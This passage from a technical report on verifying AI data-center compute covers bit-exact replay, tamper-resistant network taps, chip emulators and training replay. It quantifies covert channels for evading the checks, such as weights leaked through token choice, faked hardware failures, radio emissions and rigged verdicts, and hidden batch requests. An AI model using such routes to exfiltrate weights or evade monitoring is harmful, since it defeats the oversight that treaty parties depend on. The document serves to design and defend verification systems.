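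Three different clusters can agree in every bit only if each reproduces the rounding of the prover's chip. Cankaya now thinks they can do this without identical hardware, so the working paper no longer requires the untrusted copy but keeps it as an option. No one has yet tested the whole architecture against attackers in a laboratory.

### An older scheme for two untrusted computers

Running a program twice and comparing the results is an old way to catch hardware faults. *CoRReCt* ("compute, record, replay, compare"), by Dörre, Liebel and colleagues, adapts it to computers that an attacker may control. The scheme protects a user who has two ordinary computers and fears that somebody has tampered with one of them.

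A simple trusted device, the input-output interface, sends the same inputs to both computers, the recorder and the replayer. The recorder runs the program and logs every event that could differ between runs, such as the exact moment a network packet arrives. It sends this log to the replayer, which runs the program in step with the recorder and repeats the same events. The interface compares the two computers' versions of each outgoing message, releases the message if they are identical, and stops if they are not.

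The computers can be quite different, such as a Windows machine with an Intel processor and an OpenBSD machine with an ARM processor. Both run the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that behaves the same on either system. This makes exact agreement between different devices possible, but it also slows the program down, which Dörre and colleagues accept.

If the interface and at least one computer are honest, the user provably gets either a correct result or no result. A rigged computer can still force the run to stop, and its choice of when to stop can reveal information. If the program sends *n* messages, the scheme adds a leak of at most log₂ *n* bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 messages. If an attacker can also observe the timing of messages, this limit holds only when the recorder is honest.

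Cankaya's pair has a similar structure. The prover's original machine acts as the recorder, the URD as the replayer, and the TRD or the instructor as the interface. The settings in the record, such as the seed and batch sizes, take the place of the recorder's notes. They also create the same weakness as in CoRReCt, where a rigged recorder can choose the random events that an honest replayer must repeat. Dörre and colleagues therefore have the two computers generate their random numbers together, so that neither can determine them alone. An AI service could choose its random seeds in the same way, which would give the prover one less place to hide a hint.

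The main difference is that CoRReCt's proof requires one of the two computers to be honest. In an arms-control agreement, the prover controls the original machine and may also have built the URD, so the verifier has to assume that both are rigged, and the proof does not apply. The TRD is the only honest computer, and it can confirm the result only to within its tolerance. For discrepancies smaller than that, Cankaya relies on keeping the two rigged machines from coordinating.

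CoRReCt checks every message before it is sent, while Cankaya's pair checks a small sample afterwards. The pair therefore needs far less computation, but it can only deter cheating, not prevent it.

Dörre and colleagues mention in a footnote that their scheme may offer some protection even when both computers are rigged, provided that the attackers do not cooperate, as when hostile states have each compromised one of the computers. A verifier could therefore get its exact copy from a rival of the prover. The rival may have rigged the chip for its own purposes, but it has little reason to build in the prover's hidden rule.

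## Comparing results without revealing the prover's secrets

A replay exposes the model, the program and the customer's text to the device that runs it. A rival who obtained the weights could use the model without paying to train it. The kernels, the training code and the model's architecture contain methods competitors could copy. Customers' messages may hold trade secrets, medical details or military plans. Even the volume of traffic reveals how much business a provider is doing.

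These designs let the verifier's devices handle the prover's secret data on the prover's site. Outside the site, the verifier receives only hashes and verdicts, and the prover can check every bit of them.

### One message from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a lawyer asks a chat service about a merger that the two companies have not announced. Cankaya's working paper traces such a request through the system. The message arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data center decrypts it. The decrypted message then crosses a network tap, which hashes it and sends the hash to the verifier. The answer leaves through the same tap, which hashes it too. The prover stores both texts and keeps a list, called the manifest, of which hashes belong to which request.

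Weeks later, the verifier challenges one of those hashes. The prover sends the texts, the weights and the settings to the isolated replay site in the same data center. Devices there check the texts against the hash, run the request again and compare the results with the record. If both match, the verifier learns that the hash passed.

| Stage | What the prover sees | What the verifier's devices on the site see | What the verifier outside the site sees |
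|---|---|---|---|
| Message and answer cross the tap | Texts and hashes | Texts, briefly | Hashes |
| Prover stores the record | Texts and manifest | Nothing | Nothing new |
| Verifier issues a challenge | The chosen hash | The chosen hash | The chosen hash |
| Devices replay the request | The data it supplied | Texts, weights, program and settings | Nothing |
| Devices release the verdict | The verdict | The verdict | The verdict |

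If the prover computed the hashes itself, it could send the customer one answer and hash another. The tap prevents this by hashing the bits on the cable. But the batch size and the intermediate results stay inside the data center and never cross the cable, so the prover has to commit to them separately.

The tap has very simple circuits and cannot detect where one message ends and the next begins, so it hashes a fixed number of packets at a time. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover has to supply both requests. The prover may also give the verifier a public version of the manifest that labels, for instance, some hashes as part of a customer's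 request and others as part of a file download. The verifier can then choose what kind of record to challenge, and the replay site will expose any false label.

A hash keeps a text secret only if the text is hard to guess. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and recover the text one token at a time by matching the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month. With 1,000 plausible tokens at each position, that is enough to guess about 7 tokens in a row. They recommend sending at least 10 tokens per message or hashing packets in larger groups, such as 100 at a time.

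The larger groups are safer because a good language model often leaves far fewer than 1,000 plausible continuations. With only eight at each position, the same chip could guess about 23 tokens. Request numbers and timestamps in the packets also make guessing harder if the verifier cannot predict them.

### A tap that neither side has to trust

Whichever side builds the processor that computes the hashes could abuse it, and a chip that both sides trust is hard to make. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a tap in which each side's processors monitor the other's. They call it the Secure Gateway Device, and Cankaya calls it the border patrol device in Part III. The verifier supplies the hash processor, and the prover controls what can leave it.

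The prover's main tool is the passive optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibers fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. An inspector with a microscope only has to confirm that it contains only glass, and either side can remove a splitter and send it to a laboratory. A splitter on the cable to the verifier lets the prover check every outgoing hash by recalculating it.

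The tap also forwards the traffic it hashes, so a rigged tap could alter that traffic, for example to sabotage a training run. Splitters before and after the tap let the prover compare the traffic entering it with the traffic leaving it.

Some connections should carry data in only one direction. For example, the verifier's challenges have to enter the replay site without opening a way out for secrets. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. As an extra precaution, the sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The prover can put splitters on both sides of the isolator to check for light going the wrong way.

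Copying the bits would miss any information hidden in the light itself. A rigged transmitter could vary the wavelength, polarization or exact timing of its pulses in ways that the prover's receiver does not register. The hashes therefore first go to a device that the prover controls. It converts the light into an electrical signal, then sends the same bits as new light on its own schedule, which removes any hidden variation in the original light.

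This means the prover's device could change the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the hash processor, which compares it with what it originally sent. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could be used to hide data, so each side records when the hashes arrive.

Neither side now has to trust the other's processors, though each still has to trust its own. A side that finds a discrepancy also needs a way to raise the alarm that the other side cannot block, and Cankaya lists this among the open questions.

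### Random numbers that neither side chooses

The verifier also wants the tap to keep the prover from smuggling out the results of any forbidden work it runs in the data center. Replay checks the content of the answers, but it can't reproduce each packet's header, which contains addresses, port numbers and other technical details. A computer that opens a connection may choose its port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each choice can carry almost 15 bits of smuggled data.

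The tap therefore contains an active warden, a device that overwrites such fields. It can fill unused space with zeros. Other fields have to stay unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess a connection's starting number might hijack the connection. Whoever chose these random numbers could use them to send messages.

A coin-flip protocol lets the prover's device and the verifier's device generate random numbers together. Each device picks a random number and commits to it with a hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they agree, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result because each committed before seeing the other's number. The devices prepare long lists of results in advance so traffic does not have to wait. Both sides watch the outgoing packets through splitters and check that the warden used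 the next number on the list.

Changing a port number would normally prevent replies from reaching the right program, so the warden keeps a table of the original numbers and restores them in replies. It also holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

### What still gets through the tap

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. For a data center with 100,000 GPUs, they assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token leaves in its own packet of about 200 bytes:

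*100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 billion bytes per second = 320 Gb/s*

Cankaya concludes that 400 Gb/s would be enough, which ordinary network cards can handle. That is still about 10,000 times the speed of the simulation. The estimate is for serving customers, and training traffic is different. Other groups have built fast versions of the individual parts but have not combined them, and security specialists have not yet attacked the combined design.

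Cankaya and colleagues also admit that the device does not limit hidden messages coming in. A prompt or an image can contain coded instructions for a secret job, so the prover can still start forbidden work. The tap only makes it hard to get the results out, and if the result is as short as "yes" or "no", hardly any data has to leave. The paper relies on other checks for such cases, including taps inside the data center and tests for the traces that hidden work leaves in rounding errors.

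The choice of tokens is by far the largest remaining outgoing channel. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a prover can hide 0.1 bits in each token if the replay tolerates small differences. A center with 200,000 GPUs could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring an exact match prevents most of this leakage, so the tap and precise replay depend on each other.

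A much smaller channel would remain even if replay were exact. Hardware sometimes fails in the middle of an answer, and the prover could fake a failure at a chosen token. With up to 8,000 possible stopping points, each failure can carry about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day among 200,000 GPUs, so a prover who stayed near that rate could send roughly 1,000 bits a day.

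### How much a verdict can give away

The verifier's device at the replay site could leak the prover's secrets through its verdicts, because it has held the weights and the lawyer's message. The verifier learns almost nothing about the data from a long series of passes, but a rigged device could deliberately signal by reporting a false mismatch or refusing to agree with the other devices. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit. He wants the two sides to agree on a limit for these faults, beyond which an investigation begins.

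Counting one bit per fault underestimates the leak if the verifier receives a separate verdict for every claim, because the position of each fault also carries information. Suppose the site releases 1,000 verdicts a day and the budget allows up to three faults. There are about 167 million ways to place them, so the pattern can carry about 27 bits. Releasing one combined verdict a day, at a fixed time, would limit the leak to one bit a day, but after a failure the verifier would no longer know which claim to investigate.

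Data could also leave the building without using the cables at all. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, cites laboratory attacks that read radio signals from a computer's memory at about 1,000 bits per second from 3 meters away, and about 100 from 7 meters. At the higher rate, a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leave:

*10¹² weights × 8 bits = 8 × 10¹² bits*

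*8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 254 years*

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar figure for a smaller model. At 5,000 bits per second, 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years to leak. The survey argues that tolerating such low rates makes shielding a data center far cheaper than blocking every bit.

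### When the secret is short

A short secret, such as the lawyer's message or a new training method, can leak far sooner. The table compares the radio leak with the 27 bits a day that a rigged device could send through its verdicts. The times are calculated at 8 bits per character and 3,000 characters per page, and compression would shorten them for text.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1,000 bits per second | At 27 bits a day |
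|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion 8-bit weights | 8 × 10¹² | 254 years | 800 million years |
| Ten pages on a training method | 240,000 | 4 minutes | 24 years |
| A message of 500 characters | 4,000 | 4 seconds | 5 months |
| An encryption key | 256 | Under a second | 9 days |
| Whether the merger will go ahead | 1 | Immediate | 1 day |

Cankaya accepts that this is a problem at the replay site, where he thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. He relies on the stricter shielding that such a small site allows. If the shielding works, a rigged device can leak information only through its verdicts, and that channel is too slow to send ten pages while the method is still new.

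Sampling also helps protect customers. If a service answers 17 billion requests a day and the verifier replays 10,000 of them, a lawyer's message has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of reaching the replay site. If it did, a rigged device there would have to identify it as valuable by itself. Sampling doesn't protect training methods or kernels, because the same program may be part of thousands of replays.

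Where the tap records encrypted traffic, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover hand over the encryption keys only after the connection has closed, so the keys need not enter the site while they are in use. A verifier who had recorded the same traffic elsewhere could still use the keys to decrypt it.

The verifier also risks being caught if it reports false mismatches, because the prover can rerun the record and each false report leaves evidence. A verifier that wants to preserve the agreement therefore cannot send many. But none of these measures can rule out the leak of a single bit, such as whether the merger will go ahead. A customer that cannot accept even a one-bit leak would have to keep its requests out of the replay system, and the verifier would then have to accept records it can never check.

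### What the taps would cost

Taps at the edge of the data center are cheap because so little data passes there. Cankaya estimates that a center with 200,000 GPUs answering customers at full capacity would send about 600 Gb/s. He had no data on what else such centers send, so he multiplied this by 100. Tapping the larger amount would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of that size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add slightly less than 0.01 percent. This estimate covers only parts, not engineering or the guards who make sure that no cable bypasses the taps.

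The prover would spend far more on storing its records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of records a year, enough to fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Nearly all of this is metadata attached to each token, such as the model's name and the request number. Storing only the tokens and rebuilding the metadata when needed would make the records much smaller.

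Taps inside the data center would show more, because they capture the numbers that GPUs exchange while they work, but they would also cost more, about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the price of the center. The low end is for a unit of 256 GPUs worth about $12 million. Cankaya would put a splitter on each of 256 fibers and have an optical switch connect one at random to a single FPGA, for about $25,000. The cost rises where the existing transceivers do not work with splitters and need replacing. Taps on the network that connects the GPUs to storage would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

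Internal taps also make secrecy harder to preserve. The prover cannot store everything its GPUs send each other and may not be able to recreate the numbers exactly, so a hash of that traffic might be impossible to check later. Cankaya suggests that the taps could store the sampled numbers instead of hashes, but the verifier's devices would then hold fragments of the prover's actual computation.

Splitters do not work on copper cables, which connect the GPUs inside many of the newest racks. Cankaya expects that a single upcoming rack with 576 NVIDIA processors could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026 without sending any traffic between its processors over fiber. Tapping copper would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters.

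Similar hardware already works in other fields. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to record its network traffic, partly because regulators need evidence against traders who hide what they do. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a fast active warden, but their design assumes that everyone trusts its operator. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet built a warden into the circuits of an FPGA, a design that would be harder to attack through software.

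Amodo Design, a hardware company, is working on taps for AI data centers. Cankaya reports that Amodo has compared the available technologies and is studying whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest connections. The documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, describes Amodo as building prototypes for Plan A's approach, but reports that Amodo rated only 4 of the 17 engineering tasks as active. Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration would need only one AI server, one FPGA-based tap and one server for the checks, and would take a small team a few months.

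## Exact replay without the prover's chips

A replay on different hardware can reproduce the prover's output in every bit if it does the same arithmetic, though the two-device design assumes that only a copy of the prover's hardware can do so. If the verifier knows exactly where the prover's chip rounds, a processor that the verifier trusts can round in the same places. The two sides could also agree on an order of operations that every chip follows, or the prover could record which way it rounded whenever another chip might have rounded differently.

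If the verifier imitates the prover's chip, the prover can keep running its usual software at full speed. The other methods change the original computation and usually slow it down.

### Working out how a tensor core adds

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, uses carefully chosen inputs to find the rules that NVIDIA does not publish. Each test multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers. Each number in the result is the sum of 17 terms: 16 products and the accumulator (the running total from earlier blocks).

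To find the order of addition, Hawkeye gives a group of these 17 numbers large values that cancel to zero and makes all the others tiny. If the chip adds up the group separately first, the group sums to exactly zero and the tiny numbers remain in the result. If the chip adds a tiny number in the same step as the large ones, it drops the tiny number. A second run with zeros in place of the large values gives the result with nothing lost, for comparison.

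Badash and colleagues tested every possible group. On Ampere chips, such as the A100, the only group of more than one number to pass was the accumulator with the first eight products. This result and the one for Hopper chips, such as the H100, agree with the patterns Khattak and Mikaitis found.

To find the internal precision, Hawkeye adds 1, −1 and a small power of two. The 1 and −1 cancel, but their size determines where the chip cuts off small digits. On Ampere, the sum is 2⁻²⁴ when the small number is 2⁻²⁴, but zero when it is 2⁻²⁵. To find the rounding rule, Hawkeye replaces the power of two with three-quarters of the smallest power of two the chip keeps. Rounding to the nearest value would round this up, but the chip returns zero, so it truncates. Further tests show how the chip treats extremely small inputs and when it puts numbers into standard form.

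Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a program for ordinary processors (CPUs). It matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random block multiplications, and they report that it also exactly reproduced products of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The tests covered the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations (the L40S is Ada Lovelace) in 16-bit and 8-bit formats.

One large product, which requires about 137 billion multiplications and additions, took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, or roughly 3 billion operations per second. At that speed, a single token from a model with 8 billion weights would take about six seconds, and a request of 6,000 tokens to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about five days. Badash and colleagues had not optimized the program, and they point out that an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once.

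They also say that the auditor only needs to know which GPU did the work. This is true for a single block, but the result of a large product also depends on how the kernel divides the sums. They tested the program against kernels they had written themselves, and left attention and complete models to later work.

### How far to trust a profile

Other groups have made similar chip profiles. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers ten GPU architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. Khattak and colleagues profiled three AMD generations and compared each profile with the real chip on 10 million sets of random inputs. Whenever a profile and its chip disagreed, the researchers looked for the missing rule, added it to the profile and tested again.

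Profiles can be wrong. Earlier researchers had concluded that AMD's MI100 keeps three extra binary places when it adds, but Khattak and colleagues found that it loses no digits before the final rounding. Their findings also differ from Xie and colleagues' written description of AMD's chips but match the accompanying code.

Random tests cannot rule out a remaining error. In one step, an A100 adds eight products of FP16 numbers to an FP32 total. The inputs, including the total, contain 288 bits, so there are 2²⁸⁸ possible combinations, and 10 million tests cover almost none of them.

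An error in the profile is less dangerous to the verifier than a rigged replay device. It makes honest records fail, and the prover will complain, but it is very unlikely to make a false record match in every bit by accident.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

Cankaya's June 2026 paper on bit-exact verification extends this approach to a complete language model. His emulator runs on a CPU and predicts every intermediate result that an NVIDIA GPU would produce. It uses published tensor core profiles but also has to imitate the rest of the chip and the software.

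Exponentials and square roots were easy to capture. Each takes a single number as input, so Cankaya could run every possible input through the chip and save the outputs. The table for exponentials takes up 4 GB and covers all 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs, whereas a tensor core profile leaves some cases untested.

Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, selects a kernel for each matrix shape, so he used a library function that reports the selected kernel to build a catalog for each GPU product. A catalog of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes only a few megabytes. The emulator assigns each kernel in the catalog to one of four addition patterns.

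The emulator also has to match small software details that affect rounding. In the attention code, NVIDIA's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. PyTorch, the framework that runs the model, has changed the order of some additions between versions. Someone therefore has to update the emulator as the software changes, just as someone has to archive old versions for an exact copy.

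Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched every value on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared for an attention block with a 4,000-token text, and it reproduced a full pass through the model.

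These results compare the emulator with CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library whose code is public. The catalog becomes important for cuBLAS, the library PyTorch normally uses, whose code is not public. On an L40 with a text of 256 tokens, CUTLASS and cuBLAS differed in 71 percent of the values in one matrix product. With the catalog, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on an A100, L40S and H100, except that on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, it got 37.9 percent of the values in one product wrong. cuBLAS had used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet, whose order of addition Cankaya has not worked out. He saw this mainly with texts shorter than 250 tokens.

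The emulator handles only inference on NVIDIA chips and only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models instead. Cankaya read the code for one of these, Qwen3, and found that it combines operations the emulator already reproduces. Extending the emulator to them therefore looks feasible, but he has not yet done so.

The reported tests process a whole text in one pass, as in prefill. This is a more important gap for detecting the hidden fifth request, which leaves its trace in decode, where different kernels run. The same method should work there, since those kernels also follow fixed rules, but a verifier would need to see it tested on decode before relying on the emulator to count requests.

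### Making every chip calculate alike

If all devices add numbers in the same order, a checker doesn't have to imitate the prover's chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power. According to Gensyn's *Verde* announcement, the suppliers could range from data centers to MacBooks, so a checker will often have a different device from the prover's.

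Arun and colleagues' library, RepOps (short for "reproducible operators"), replaces the usual kernels. Multiplying two matrices involves calculating many separate sums. RepOps lets the chip calculate different sums at the same time, but adds the products within each sum one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines. Any two chips that follow the IEEE 754 rounding standard then produce the same bits. They published a demonstration in which certain Llama models give identical results on a CPU and a GPU.

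Tensor cores do not follow that standard, so RepOps can't use them. It supports only FP32 and only programs that run on a single GPU. Arun and colleagues put the slowdown on large matrix products at "less than 30%" in one place and 60 to 70 percent in another. For complete models on an A100, inference took 58 percent longer with a 1-billion-weight Llama model and 98 percent longer with an 8-billion-weight one. On the older T4, the smaller model took more than three times as long. All these comparisons are with ordinary FP32 software. Most language models run in 16-bit formats on tensor cores, so switching to RepOps would slow them down much more.

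Verde relies on this exact agreement to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation on which they disagree, then recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

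In an arms-control agreement, the verifier's own machine could be the honest provider, and with RepOps its output would match an honest prover's exactly. But the verifier could not detect the fifth request from such a match, because with a fixed order of addition the other four answers have the same bits whatever the batch size.

### What batch-invariant kernels cost

The kernels from Thinking Machines fix the order of addition on a given chip, so that the chip produces the same result at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, they use one kernel configuration for all shapes. For attention, they divide the earlier tokens into pieces of a fixed size, so a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. An ordinary kernel might divide the same text into four pieces of 250 on an idle chip and leave it whole on a busy one.

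Reports of the slowdown range from severe to almost none, partly because they measure different things.

| Method | What was measured | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Matrix multiplication alone | About 20% lower performance |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | 1,000 answers from a small model | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang, 2025 | A server using those kernels | About 34% |
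| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | DeepSeek's own kernels | "Minimal", with no overall figure |
| SGLang and vLLM, 2026 | Time per token in their built-in modes | 1.67 to 10.3 times normal |
| Detent, 2026 | Time per token | 1.04 to 1.17 times normal |

The often-quoted figure of 20 percent covers only matrix multiplication. Cankaya gives it as the loss of throughput, but the whole server took 62 percent longer. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the source of the 34 percent figure for SGLang, gives the throughput penalty as 61.5 percent, but that is the increase in time. Throughput, in answers per second, fell by about 38 percent.

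*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's technical report on its models, explains how its engineers avoided much of the loss. They wrote two attention kernels that add numbers in the same order. One handles each text on a single processor of the GPU, which works well when the chip is busy. The other spreads a text over several processors when some would otherwise be idle. They also replaced cuBLAS with their own matrix library, DeepGEMM, and tuned it to run as fast as the usual split sums in most major cases.

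The newest measurements support DeepSeek's account. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that many fast kernels already give the same result at every batch size. Results vary because the serving software switches between kernels as the batch changes. They fixed only the few values that control this choice and tuned them to the expected traffic. On four H100s, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B then ran only 4 to 17 percent slower than normal. The built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar serving program, were far slower, although the worst figure comes from an overloaded server whose queue kept growing. Detent's speed depends on the tuning, and one test took more than four times as long with settings meant for a different kind of traffic.

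Gond and colleagues also try to save time with LLM-42, which generates tokens with the usual fast kernels, then checks them with a fixed order of addition and redoes any that differ. LLM-42 checks only requests that need repeatable answers, but a verifier challenges records unpredictably, so every request would need checking. When Xin and colleagues ran LLM-42 on all requests, its typical response time was four to five times Detent's.

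None of these kernels makes different kinds of chip produce identical outputs. Xin and colleagues state that their kernels' outputs match only for the same model, hardware setup and settings. A verifier with another kind of chip would still need an emulator, although the emulator would have fewer kernels to imitate. Because these kernels erase the trace that the fifth request leaves in the rounding, an agreement that relies on rounding to count requests would have to prohibit them, even though they now have few drawbacks for developers and make training more stable.

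### Recording the doubtful roundings

An earlier method, from Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), lets each side add numbers in its own order. It is designed for a client who pays a company to train a model and wants an outside auditor to repeat the training. The company calculates in FP64, which has far more digits than the model needs, and rounds to FP32 after each layer. The differences between chips mostly affect the extra digits, so rounding usually removes them.

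Rounding fails to make the two chips agree when a value lies almost exactly between two possible results. Suppose both chips round to two decimal places. The company's chip gets 0.12499 and rounds it to 0.12, while the auditor's chip gets 0.12501 and rounds it to 0.13. To prevent this, the company logs for each value whether it rounded up, rounded down, or the auditor can ignore the entry. The auditor then rounds the doubtful values the same way the company did.

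Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. They got identical models on an NVIDIA A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the audit took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. After compression, the log took up 91 to 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2, so 100,000 steps with even this small language model would need about 2 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can tell in advance which values will need correcting.

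Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between chips stay within the extra digits. They also object to the log's size, but they attribute the 18 MB to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The model had less than a tenth that many weights, which makes their objection to the log's size stronger.

A dishonest company could also choose which way to round the doubtful values. With 25 of them, it could pick from about 34 million versions of a training step, or hide 25 bits of data in its choice. Srivastava and colleagues reply that every version still comes from the agreed data and settings, so the company could not insert just any backdoor. They leave open what the company could achieve by choosing among the versions. Srivastava and Boneh later worked on Hawkeye, which needs no log and leaves the company's computation unchanged.

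### What the untrusted copy is still good for

With a good emulator, a verifier can replay the computation exactly on a machine it trusts. The verifier needs an accurate profile of the prover's chip, the order of addition in every kernel, and a complete record of the settings. The program must also avoid atomic additions, because no emulator can predict their order.

A trusted CPU that meets these conditions closes the main loophole in the two-device design, which is a hidden rule that makes both the prover's machine and the untrusted copy add a request to every declared batch. The CPU has no such rule, so its output bits differ from theirs whenever the extra request affects the rounding. The verifier must take its measurements from chips and software that it obtained independently, because profiling a rigged chip could copy the hidden rule into the emulator.

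The untrusted copy is still much faster than the CPU, so the verifier could have the copy replay 10,000 requests and then have the CPU recheck a random 100 of those the copy confirmed. If the copy had falsely confirmed 300 of the 10,000, the CPU would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The verifier would choose the 100 only after receiving all the copy's outputs, so a rigged copy could not give correct results for just those requests.

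The verifier could save more work by checking single operations, as Verde's referee does. The copy would provide the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication, and the CPU would recompute a few chosen at random. A wrong batch size can change the kernel in many of a model's layers, so a small sample might be enough to detect it.

The CPU's speed limits how much work it can take over. Cankaya's estimate of the number of CPUs an audit needs allows for a tenfold slowdown from emulation. That would make each server CPU roughly 600 times as fast as Hawkeye's unoptimized program on the Apple chip, but his paper reports no timings for the emulator. Other trusted hardware could be faster. Badash and colleagues suggest running their program on GPUs with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every chip. Cankaya also mentions custom accelerators that add and round in the same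 way as the prover's chip. Either could allow the trusted device to replay the computation exactly.

If nobody has profiled a chip, its computation can be replayed exactly only on another chip of the same model. The profiles described here leave out AMD's newest generation, CDNA 4, which Khattak and colleagues had no access to, and Huawei's Ascend processors, on which *DeepSeek-V4* reports tests of some of its software. An American verifier checking a Chinese data center full of Ascend processors would have to buy some to profile, or persuade Huawei to publish the rules of their arithmetic.

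The copy can also help explain a mismatch. If the copy's output matches the prover's and the CPU's does not, either the emulator has an error or the copy shares a hidden rule with the prover's machine. The verifier can find out which by running the record on an independently bought chip of the same model.

### The trusted machine still sees the secrets

Emulation does little to protect the prover. The verifier's CPU still has to hold the weights, prompts and program, and it is no easier for the prover to inspect for hidden transmitters than a GPU. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a company that fine-tunes a secret model can use their method only with auditors it is willing to show the weights.

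Emulation exposes more about the prover's custom kernels than an untrusted copy does. To emulate a kernel, the verifier has to know the order of its additions, which may reveal some of the methods that make it fast. An untrusted copy can run the compiled kernel without anyone on the verifier's side understanding it.

Emulation makes it easier for the prover to check the verdict. An emulator that uses only integer arithmetic, as a hash function does, gives the same result on every correctly working chip. The prover can therefore run it on its own CPU, work out what the verifier's machine should report, and hold back any message that differs. The prover would then notice if the verifier's machine reported a true record as false.

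This protects only the official channel. The CPU could still leak short secrets by radio, so it has to stay in the same shielded room as any other replay device.

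## Replaying training runs

Most methods for exact replay deal with inference, where the weights stay fixed and a verifier can check each request separately. In training, each step updates the weights that the next step uses, so a rounding difference in one step affects every later step. To check step 50,000, a verifier must either have the training state after step 49,999 or repeat all the earlier steps.

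### Why training is harder to repeat

A training step with the Adam optimizer starts from three numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages. If each number takes 4 bytes, a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights takes up 1.2 terabytes.

A large run also splits each batch across thousands of chips. Each chip computes a gradient from its share of the examples, and the chips add these gradients together before the optimizer changes the weights. The order of addition affects the rounding, just as it does within a chip. Four chips might calculate (a + b) + (c + d) or ((a + b) + c) + d, depending on their communication software and how the cables connect them. The order may change mid-run if the developer continues on a different number of chips, so the record has to include the order used. A smaller cluster can then reproduce the sum by computing the gradients one after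 another and adding them in the recorded order.

The backward pass, which computes the gradient, is the hardest part of training to replay. In the forward pass, one processor usually computes each number in the result, but in the backward pass many processors may contribute to the same number. For example, if the word "the" appears 5,000 times in a batch, every appearance contributes to the gradient of the weights that represent "the". Atomic addition is a fast way to add up these contributions, but it makes the step impossible to repeat exactly.

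In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured how quickly such differences grow. They trained ResNet-20, a small image model, for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two final models were about 96 percent as far apart as two models trained from different starting weights with the data in different orders. When they repeated only one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1 percent of that distance.

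Switching on PyTorch's repeatable operations reduced the 96 percent to 57 percent. It also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and it did not help with the larger ResNet-50. Some of the randomness evidently came from operations the setting did not cover.

### Replaying one segment at a time

Because differences build up over a long run, the verifier checks short segments, as in Shavit's framework. The prover commits to regular checkpoints and to the batches, seeds and settings used between them. For each segment the verifier challenges, the replay device starts from one checkpoint and applies the recorded batches in order. A checking device then compares the result with the next checkpoint.

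The checkpoint that ends one segment must also start the next. Otherwise the prover could present segments that are each genuine but do not lead to the model it claims to have trained.

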